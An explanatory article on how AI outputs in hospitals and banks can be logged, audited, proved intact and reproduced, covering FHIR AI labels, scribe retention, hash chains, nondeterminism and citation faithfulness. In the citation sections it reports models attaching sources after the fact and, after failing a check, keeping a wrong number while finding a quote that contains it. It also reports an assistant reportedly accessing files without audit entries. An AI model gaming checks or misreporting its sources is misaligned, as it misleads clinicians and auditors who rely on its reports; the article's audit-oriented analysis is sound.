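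The access log stays in the hospital when the note goes to a specialist elsewhere, so the specialist may have no way to know that a language model drafted the note. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, is writing a guide to deal with this, called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. FHIR is HL7's data format, which divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a lab result or a care plan. Under the guide, every resource that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". A system can check for the code without looking anything else up.

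The guide also describes an optional, fuller record called Provenance. It can link a resource to the AI system and version that produced it, the prompt, the patient data the system received, and any person who checked the result. In one of HL7's examples, an AI system converts a PDF of lab results into structured data. The Provenance record lists the system as author, a person as verifier, and the PDF as input.

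An earlier build of HL7's guide did not require the code, because HL7 thought labels could have adverse effects in some uses. That build also suggested that recording the whole process, including human reviews, tool calls and automatic checks, "may not be justified beyond initial model use". A later build makes the code mandatory, but it is a working version that HL7 has not authorised for publication.

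The code is the same whether a model wrote a whole note or one line of it, and it doesn't show whether a doctor reviewed the result. If most visit notes begin as AI drafts, most will carry the code and readers will probably stop noticing it. The guide also allows labels on individual parts of a resource, but nobody can label a missing instruction. Provenance could lead an investigator to the instruction if it listed the transcript as an input and somebody had kept the transcript.

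An ambient scribe is software that drafts notes from a recorded conversation. For every visit it produces audio, an interim transcript, a draft and metadata. According to Physicians Practice (2026), the vendor holds all of these. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio.

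Published policies differ in how long they allow:

| Hospital or vendor | What happens to the recording or visit data |
|---|---|
| UCSF Health | Permanent deletion of recordings within 30 days |
| Penn Medicine | Routine deletion of audio after a short time; the recording never enters the chart |
| EverHealth Scribe | Deletion of audio when the clinician finalises the note |
| Insight Health | Destruction of visit data after 30, 60 or 90 days; audit metadata without patient information stays for six years |
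| Athelas | No deletion until the customer sets a limit, then removal of older audio, transcripts and related AI data |

UCSF Health and Penn Medicine publish their policies for patients. The other three policies come from the help pages of the vendors OfficeEMR (*Using EverHealth Scribe Safely*), Insight Health and Athelas.

The patient with the abnormal blood test was due to repeat it after six weeks. A 30-day policy would delete the recording 12 days before anyone could notice that he had missed the repeat test. A 60-day limit would leave the hospital 18 days to notice the missed test, suspect the note, and ask for the recording. Delayed follow-up is often discovered much later, when the patient returns with worse symptoms.

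The policies mostly cover audio and transcripts, and it is harder to find out whether the unedited draft and the doctor's changes are kept. No study seems to have measured this. Patient-record systems usually keep earlier versions of a signed note when someone amends it, but a draft that stays in the vendor's software until the doctor approves it may never reach the record system. In that case, the hospital has no draft to compare with the doctor's final wording.

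Some lawyers favour keeping drafts and system logs out of the medical record. Alaap Shah of Epstein Becker Green recommends putting clinician-reviewed content in the record, handling drafts under a separate retention policy, and filing system logs with the technical documents. A hospital could still keep drafts for years under this approach, but in practice anything outside the record is easier to delete.

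Patients may not be able to get the audio or transcript even while they exist. iScribe gives patients neither, and describes the signed note as the "source of truth". OfficeEMR tells clinicians they can share the transcript with patients who ask. The man whose test was missed would be much better off with the second policy, because he says the signed note is wrong.

### What banks and brokers keep

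A credit decision file normally contains the application, the credit bureau's report, the values the bank calculated from them, the score, the outcome and a copy of the letter to the applicant. If the loan officer overrode the model, the file should also contain the reason. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep much of this, and the whole file is short enough for one person to read.

The record's usefulness depends on whether the bank keeps the raw figures as well as the calculated ones. Suppose the applicant earns $5,000 a month and the bureau reported debt payments of $2,600, so the scoring model received a ratio of 52%. If $100 of those payments belonged to a loan she had already paid off, the correct ratio would be 50%, and she should have got the loan. She can find the mistake in minutes if the file lists each debt, but if it stores only "52%", she has no specific entry to dispute.

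A broker's record of a trade contains the account, the security, the quantity and price, the times the order arrived and was executed, and the person responsible. In the European Union, an investment firm's report to its regulator must identify any algorithm that made the decision to trade. The report shows which program acted, but not what market data it had received at that moment.

Records of financial advice contain more prose. They describe the client's circumstances and aims, what the adviser recommended, and often why it suited the client. If a language model drafted the section on the client's aims from a recorded meeting, the file may look exactly like one the adviser wrote. A misunderstanding in the draft then becomes the official record of what the client wanted.

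### Recording changes and approvals

So far these records concern single requests and decisions. Ojewale and colleagues also want organisations to record the system's history, and use two imagined cases to show why.

In one scenario, a bank deploys an assistant called BankGPT to answer customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers still make the lending decisions. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable for their income. When the complaint reaches the risk team months later, the team needs to know which model version was live in that channel, what its instructions and settings were, which customers had access, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. The team can't get this from a credit file, because the customer was only asking for advice and nobody had made a lending decision.

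In the second case, the health system with a cluster of delayed follow-ups uses an assistant called NoteAssist. The safety team wants to know which version and template produced each affected note and how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits.

The proposed audit trail covers a model's whole life, from its training data and the choice of a base model through testing and deployment to incidents and repairs. Software writes the technical events automatically. If an engineer changes the prompt template, for instance, the system adds an event called `ServingConfigChanged`. People add three kinds of event themselves:

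- an approval, such as permission to deploy a version;
- a risk waiver, which allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose;
- an attestation, which is a formal statement, for example that the testing was complete.

Each of these includes the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, and the model, dataset or deployment it applies to.

All events share the same core fields, including the time, actor, event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can therefore list every event for one deployment in order and see whether an engineer changed the template before or after the committee approved it. Ojewale and colleagues also allow for stricter rules in risky settings, such as requiring an approval before a completed deployment can be logged.

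In the NoteAssist case, the trail could show whether the hospital had tested how often drafts left out follow-up actions, and whether a safeguard for mandatory sections was on. If the delays began a week after someone changed the template, the team would have good reason to investigate that change first.

The trail might not contain the draft itself. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text for privacy reasons. They suggest that entries for single requests hold hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, and pointers to fuller logs under tighter control. A hash can confirm that a saved draft is the original, but nobody can recreate a lost draft from it, so the hospital still has to keep the fuller log.

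Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library that connects to common training and web software, to show that the idea works technically. They did not test it in a bank or hospital. The automatic events look easy enough to collect, but the approvals depend on busy people entering an honest reason each time. If a committee writes only "approved as discussed", the field is filled in but an investigator can't learn from it why the committee approved.

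### A log entry for the visit note

Suppose the hospital's scribe uses the OpenTelemetry defaults, and the hospital adds its own identifiers for the doctor and the visit. An investigator joins the result to the access log of the patient-record system. The combined entry for the note with the missing blood test might look like this:

| Source | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | User | doctor-0417 |
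| Hospital software | Visit | visit-88213 |
| Scribe, chart search | Start time | 12 October 2026, 14:31:58 |
| Scribe, chart search | `gen_ai.operation.name` | retrieval |
| Scribe, chart search | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | patient-charts |
| Scribe, drafting | Start time | 12 October 2026, 14:32:01 |
| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.request.model` | note-model |
| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.response.model` | note-model-2026-09-15 |
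| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.request.temperature` | 0.3 |
| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 6,412 |
| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 538 |
| Scribe, drafting | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | stop |
| Access log | Draft opened | 14:33:10 |
| Access log | Note signed | 14:34:02 |

The entry's finish reason is "stop", so the model ended the note by itself. If it had reached the length limit, the field would contain "length", and the investigator would suspect that the end of the note, where follow-up instructions usually go, had been cut off. The prompt's 6,412 tokens are plausible for a transcript with some chart passages, but 900 would suggest that much of the conversation never reached the model. The doctor signed 52 seconds after opening the draft, which is enough time to read a short note but not to check it carefully against memory.

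The investigator still could not answer these questions:

- Did the transcript contain the instruction to repeat the test, or had the speech recognition missed it?
- Which passages did the chart search return, and was the abnormal result among them?
- What did the hospital's instructions ask for, and did the template have a heading for follow-up?
- Did the draft mention the test before the doctor edited it?
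- What did the doctor change?
- Had anyone altered the template or approved a new model version shortly before the visit?
- Did other notes from the same week leave out follow-up tests?

The hospital could answer the questions about the instruction and the doctor's edits from the transcript, the draft and the signed note. The retrieved passages and the instructions would each have to come from an opt-in field or a separate store. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would cover the changes and approvals. To answer the last question, the hospital would need the same records for many other visits, so it would have to keep the text routinely, not only after a complaint.

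Size is a weak reason not to keep the prompt and draft. A token is roughly four characters of English, so this prompt and draft together are about 28,000 characters. IPCSG mentions a health system that used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits in one year. At 28,000 characters each, the text of all those visits would take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Telemetry services charge much more for storage and limit the size of each field, but a hospital can keep the text elsewhere. Privacy is the stronger objection, because the text would contain what patients told their doctors.

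## Can a record be proved intact, and can the decision be run again?

A bank or hospital can show that nobody has edited a log entry since the software wrote it, if it set up a way to check this beforehand. Whether it can run a decision again depends mostly on the kind of model. A scoring model will usually return the same score from the same inputs years later. A language model on a provider's servers may return different text from the same inputs within the hour, and the provider may withdraw the model within a year or two.

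### How a hash chain exposes an edited entry

Suppose the man who missed his repeat blood test complains, and the hospital's log becomes evidence. In the log, the doctor opened the draft at 14:33:10 and signed it 52 seconds later. Someone with database access could change the opening time to 14:32:10, so that the doctor seems to have spent almost two minutes on the draft. An ordinary database table might keep no trace of that edit.

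Cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable, because changing one character of a text produces an unrelated code. The most common hash function, SHA-256, gives codes of 64 characters however long the text is, and nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same code. Storing a hash beside each entry achieves little by itself, because whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too. A hash chain therefore computes each code from the entry and the previous code together:

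*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

SHA-256 is too long to work through by hand, but a toy function shows how the chain works. It takes the time of each entry as a number, adds the previous entry's code (0 for the first entry), multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last four digits as the new code.

| Entry | Original time | Code in the log | Time after the edit | Code an auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
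| 1. Draft created | 143201 | 8437 | 143201 | 8437 |
| 2. Draft opened | 143310 | 4639 | **143210** | **0939** |
| 3. Note signed | 143402 | 7517 | 143402 | **0617** |

The auditor computes 0939 for the second entry and finds 4639 in the log, so the check fails. If the editor also replaces 4639 with 0939, the check fails at the third entry instead. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every code from there to the end of the log.

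Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain in seconds. The chain protects against tampering by the hospital itself only if a copy of the latest code is kept where the hospital can't change it, such as with a regulator or an outside timestamping service. If the hospital had sent 7517 to one of them that evening, a rewritten chain ending in 0617 would not match. The outside copy also reveals entries cut from the end. Without it, someone could delete the third entry, and the remaining two would pass the check.

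Three other techniques often accompany hash chains. With a digital signature, the logging software signs each code with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. But a hospital that holds the secret key can also sign a rewritten log. Write-once storage, one of the two options that the SEC gives broker-dealers, prevents changes and deletions until a set date. A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains. An auditor can check one entry among a million against that final code using about 20 other codes, without seeing any other patient's entry.

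### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log, so an incomplete log can still pass every check. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed a fault in August 2025 that had reportedly let 365 Copilot access files without an audit log entry, and it reportedly chose not to notify customers.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested how well different checks catch such omissions. Two small models reconciled figures in 48 runs, three for each case. He then deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from copies of the records. Comparing the three runs of a case revealed nothing, because the same calls were missing from each. A check of the records' format accepted all of them. A check for the names of required tools caught 24 of the 48 and missed the cases that the model could solve without tools. Only a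 comparison with a second record, made by the software that ran the tools, caught all 48. A bank could similarly compare its log of credit checks with the credit bureau's record of the bank's requests.

A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Nian and colleagues therefore treat integrity as one of five conditions for an audit. The other four require the record to include the relevant actions, their context, enough detail to check them against a policy, and the identity of the people or components responsible. They point out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check in every case. If a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether a required approval took place, however many events the log contains.

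They grade integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes, and one of those was the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose. A security scan of the six well-known open-source agent projects they examined produced 617 findings, 44% of them critical. These were mostly flaws such as tools that accept unchecked input, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the logs.

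Tamper-evident records can be written with little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, software that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

If all the logs are missing, an auditor can sometimes recover part of the history from the text itself. In one method, several agents leave hidden statistical signals in the words they generate. The method matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent under normal conditions, but only 21% to 25% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. It works only if someone built in the signals beforehand.

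### Replaying the record and reproducing the decision

Replaying a record means showing what the system received and what it produced. Reproducing a decision means running the same system again on the same inputs. (Some researchers call this "replay".) Replay needs only a complete record, while reproduction needs everything that affects the output to be unchanged.

Rerunning a decision can expose a record that was wrong from the start, even if its hash chain is intact. Suppose the bank's log contains debt payments of 52% and a score of 640, but the archived formula gives 634. The bank then knows that the debt figure, the score or the recorded model version is wrong.

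A bank that runs its own scoring model can keep everything needed for this. A hospital that uses a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's servers, controls much less:

| What must be unchanged | Who controls it when the model is hosted |
|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers the model learned in training) | The provider; the customer can request a dated version while it is available |
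| The settings | The customer, as far as the provider accepts them |
| The prompt, including instructions and template | The customer, or the vendor of the note-drafting software |
| The retrieved documents | The customer, if it saved the text as the model received it |
| The software that runs the model | The provider |
| The hardware, and the other requests that share it | The provider |

Even the settings are only partly under the customer's control. The most important, *temperature*, determines how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. A *seed*, the starting number for the random choices, should make those choices repeatable at higher temperatures. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study on removing patients' identities from notes, used models through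 Amazon's Bedrock service, whose interface offered no seed setting. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, rejected the temperature setting.

It is now common for commercial language model deployments to reject or ignore a temperature setting of 0. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two commercial services. Of these 14 deployments, eight rejected the setting and four accepted it but ignored it.

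Anyone rerunning a decision must choose how to handle retrieved documents. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the system looks everything up again, from a controlled rerun, which uses saved copies of the earlier results. If someone has corrected the patient's chart since the visit, a live rerun tests the model on different facts. In a controlled rerun, the agent may search for something it did not look up the first time, and there will be no saved result for that search.

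### Why the same prompt can give different text at temperature 0

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ has 22 digits, but the computer keeps only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In a language model, these rounding differences are usually tiny, but each token depends on an enormous number of additions.

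The order changes because a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. In a large batch, each core of the processor can handle whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and add up the partial results. This is faster but changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can slightly change the numbers behind a hospital's draft.

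A common explanation for why reruns give different results had been that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this hardly matters for language models in use, because the same batch gives exactly the same result each time. Customers can still get different results because they can't choose the batch their request is processed in.

A tiny discrepancy can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Everything after that token can then change too, because each token depends on the earlier ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured token probabilities on several types of processor, found that models with probabilities near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to this, and that short answers leave fewer points where the output can change. A one-word label should therefore repeat more reliably than a visit note of 538 tokens.

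To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

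The lab then replaced the routines that do the additions with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, have built on this work. A bank that runs its own model can switch on a deterministic mode, but the customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do so.

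### How much outputs vary in practice

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They ran each task 16 times per setting, for 480 runs in all. At temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time. The outputs of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, were identical in only 12.5% of runs on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. Two mid-sized models always wrote the same database query but repeated their answers about filings only 75% and 56% of the time.

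Khatchadourian and Franco's data don't support their conclusion that large models are inherently unsuitable for regulated work of this kind, because the way a provider runs a model can produce the same pattern. Qwen3-235B, which has almost twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, became perfectly repeatable when Thinking Machines Lab changed only the software.

Suzuki's test is newer and closer to a hospital's situation. He sent 70 prompts to the 14 deployments, five times on each of two days. Each prompt contained public documents about blood glucose meters and a requirement from US guidance. The model had to label the requirement satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine, and quote its evidence. No deployment reproduced all its outputs, and 12 changed at least one label. For one requirement about the number of meters in a study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not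 satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times.

The cited evidence varied more than the labels. Through Anthropic's own service, Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts within a day and cited different passages on 23. An auditor who checked only whether the label repeated would miss half of these changes.

Naming the model in a log is also not enough to identify the system. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its full output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two had changed by the next day under the same model name.

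For comparison, Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with downloadable weights, on his own server with batch-invariant software. For each of the 70 prompts, all ten outputs over the two days were identical. With batch invariance off and eight requests at a time, outputs varied for 58 of the 70 prompts and labels varied for five. Batch invariance made the run only 18% longer. But moving the whole system to a different model of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 labels, so a record should include the hardware. Suzuki's employer sells the system he tested, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result. He also measured only whether the system repeats its answers, not whether they are correct.

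An agent's runs can differ in more ways because the agent chooses which tools to use. In one set of tests in *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 decided how to handle faulty financial records. All its runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. Sonnet quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, for example, but called the tool that escalates to a person in only one.

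Newer models still vary between runs. *DFAH-Bench* ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases in July 2026. Each model's decisions agreed across runs 94% to 95% of the time, while the full sequences of tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed 45% to 52% of the time. Some differences are harmless, such as two lookups in a different order, but others change the information the agent receives. In one case, one Sonnet run worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently and found nothing, while the other two runs found a summary of 50 earlier cases.

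Randomness can also determine whether a hospital agent orders a test for a patient at all. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 50 simulated clinical tasks and repeated each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. At a temperature of 0.05, that happened in one of 21 tasks. The models passed fewer than a third of the benchmark's tests, so these rates are weak evidence about current hospital products.

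Most variation in medical text may be less serious. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that repeated answers differed mainly in wording, with similarity in meaning between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is identical. But such an average could easily hide an error like the one in the visit note, because one missing sentence would barely change the similarity of two long drafts.

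### How long providers keep old models

Reproducing a decision also depends on the model still being available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice. OpenAI likewise stops accepting requests through its standard interface after a model's shutdown date. In a 2026 email, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*, the company gave three to six months' warning for a set of older models.

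Some models last little more than a year. OpenAI will shut down the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, 16 months later, according to a table in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. If a US bank used this version to help assess an application it refused in September 2025, Regulation B would require it to keep the application and related information until October 2027, ten months after the shutdown.

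Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from its interface on 15 June 2026, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. The versions used in *Replayable Financial Agents* date from May 2025, so nobody can now repeat the paper's experiments through that interface.

Customised models have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own data, stops working when OpenAI withdraws the base model. The mortgage assistant that Ojewale and colleagues imagine is fine-tuned, so a complaint two years after a decision might concern a model that the bank had paid to train but could no longer run.

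A provider may keep the weights after it withdraws a model, and a court might be able to order tests on them, but an ordinary customer can't count on that.

### What the bank and the hospital can do

The bank can replay and reproduce the refusal if it has the applicant's data, the version of the formula that was live that day, and the code that turned her debts and income into a ratio. If it refits the model every year, it has to archive each version. A scoring model with hundreds of steps may produce small rounding differences on a new computer, but these normally disappear when the bank rounds the score to a whole number. But if a credit agency supplied the score, the bank may have only the number, and the agency would have to rerun the calculation.

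The hospital can replay the visit note if it kept the prompt and the unedited draft, but running the software again may not reproduce that draft. A second draft that includes the blood test doesn't show that the first one did, and the doctor can't use it as evidence that the software was working properly.

While the model is still available, the hospital can run it repeatedly and count how often the draft omits the test, but a few runs are not enough. Suzuki calculates that, at 95% confidence, five identical results rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run. By the same arithmetic, the hospital would need 59 consecutive drafts that mention the test to rule out an omission rate above 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The result would also describe the model as it runs now, and the provider may have changed its software or hardware since the visit.

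A hospital that wants exact reruns has to run the model itself, which requires downloadable weights. Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, the software and the hardware drivers with the records. The EU requires medical device documentation to be kept for at least ten years, and the graphics processor needed for an exact rerun may not be available for that long. Once the last one fails, the hospital can no longer repeat the run exactly and has only the outputs it stored.

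## Do the cited sources show where an answer came from?

A citation in a language model's answer lets the reader check a statement, but the model may not have taken the statement from the cited source. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's assistant how much aspirin a pregnant patient with high blood pressure should take to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The assistant answers "81 mg a day" and cites the hospital's guideline. The guideline does recommend 81 mg, but American medical texts give that dose so often that the model could have learned it in training. It may have produced the number without using the guideline and attached a passage that matched.

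The patient gets the right dose either way, but the difference matters if the hospital raises the dose to 162 mg and the assistant still answers 81 mg while citing the new guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that models can keep using outdated knowledge from training when the prompt contains newer guidance, and can also rely too heavily on a flawed document.

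### From the question to the citation

Answering from retrieved documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has five steps, and a later reader needs a record of each.

| Step | What happens | What a log would need to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Software turns the doctor's question into a search, often with different wording | The query as sent, with any filters |
| Ranking | The search scores passages by shared words or similar meaning | The ranked list with scores, and the versions of the index and search software |
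| Prompt | The top few passages go to the model | Their exact text and order, and the version of each document |
| Answer | The model writes | The unedited answer and the model version |
| Citation | Sentences get links to passages | Which sentence links to which passage, and whether the model or other software made the link |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which a keyword search chose 30 Wikipedia passages per question, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went into the prompt. If the right passage ranked sixth, the model never received it, and only a log of the ranking would show that.

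Passages that the model received but did not cite are worth keeping too. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI agent on the records of patients with a blood cancer, and its reviewers could open both the cited and uncited documents. When the cited sources were inadequate, the reviewers could judge whether the agent had ignored or misread the right document, the search had missed it, or the record lacked the information.

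Some systems (last row of the table) write the whole answer first and then search for supporting passages. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. The finished text looks the same whether the system found the passages before or after writing the answer.

### The document as it stood that day

A document's title alone doesn't identify what the model received. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an American thyroid cancer guideline. Version 5.2024 had no explicit instruction on first treatment for one group of patients. Version 1.2025 added that starting with radiotherapy or drug treatment might be best if the cancer was growing fast or invading nearby organs. If a log names the guideline but not its version, readers can't tell which advice was in the prompt.

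Ordinary search does little to distinguish between versions of a document, because their wording may be almost identical. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example in which a question about one release of the programming software Node.js brought back passages from three releases, with conflicting information about whether a function was still safe to use.

One remedy is to store each document's version, effective date and scope as separate fields, and to exclude documents that don't apply before ranking the rest. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, compared a system of this kind with a hosted search service on 200 questions about some 73,000 Chinese official documents. Their system scored 97.7 and the hosted service scored 88.1. Their company sells the system, and the two products also used different search methods and language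 models, so filtering by version, date and scope may account for only part of the gap.

A source's recorded details can also change after the system has answered. A document becomes "superseded" only when its replacement arrives, so a database that shows only today's status can't show what the system had on file when it answered. Saving the passage text and the document's status that day with the answer avoids the problem. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) also recommends recording a source's version and any retraction separately from the versions of the software that processed it, because the two change independently.

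*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank in which a language model turned the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules. Each rule is stored with its paragraph number and source, which lets a reviewer go straight from a finding to the paragraph behind it. But the rules have no separate field for the policy's version or effective date, so the bank would have to track those elsewhere.

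### Does the source exist, and does it support the sentence?

Invented references are mainly a problem when a general chatbot supplies them itself. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot five times for references on each of 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines, then checked the results against PubMed, the US index of medical papers. Of 2,736 references, 7% were fabricated and only 49% were correct in every detail. They counted any study missing from PubMed as fabricated, so a few may have been real.

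Invented references seem to be more common in longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found none in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of the references, all of them after the eleventh. Specialised tools can invent fewer. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, while DeepSeek had fabricated 13 of its 39. If a system cites only passages from its own prompt, a simple check that each cited identifier appears in the prompt can rule out invented references.

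Whether a source supports a sentence is harder to check, because someone has to compare the two. SourceCheckup (Kevin Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) used a language model to make this comparison for the web sources that other language models cited in answers to medical questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SourceCheckup found half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) adds that neither valid links nor retrieval guaranteed full support. Full support is a strict measure, since one unsupported statement is enough for a long response to fail.

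In a newer test, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked whether the quotes were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported the whole claim. Its verdicts on a sample of 70 closely matched those of two of the researchers. The share of fully supported claims ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78% for GPT-5 mini.

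Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37%. In one case it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy, with a quote that gave the dose but not the 12 weeks. When the judge searched the sections the model had already received, the share of supported claims rose to 85%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete quotes rather than baseless claims, but a busy doctor given an incomplete quote would still have to open the guideline.

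An answer can also be wrong even when its quote is genuine. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave ten small models 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by US companies. The models had to name the page and quote the line containing the number. Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every automatic check. With the simplest set-up, 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands for millions, and 30% came from the wrong column of the right line. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the correct line but answered −2,874 million. The correct figure, 3,145 million, was in the next column.

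Telling a model that its answer had failed a check and letting it retry slightly improved overall accuracy. It never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models it increased them significantly, because a model could keep its wrong number and find a line that contained it.

### Did the model use the source?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. *Post-rationalisation* is their term for answering first and then finding a passage that fits. To test for this, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for retrieval, pasted each into a different passage, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and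 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The 55% is misleading. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control run without the pasted words. The model cited all the passages it had already cited for something else again in the control, so a high rate for those passages isn't evidence that the pasting had an effect. Previously uncited passages don't have this problem. Pasting four words into them drew a citation 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 3% of the time on a set from the wider web. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary.

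The model may still have taken Ledger's name from the right article and cited the wrong one, so pasting tests the citation more than the answer. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason for such a mismatch by swapping activations between runs of one small model. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and it could make that decision in parallel with writing the answer.

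An investigator can test where the answer itself came from by changing the fact in every retrieved passage and running the question again. In the aspirin example, this means replacing 81 mg with 162 mg. If the model now answers 162 mg, it relied on the passages, but if it still answers 81 mg, the number came from its training.

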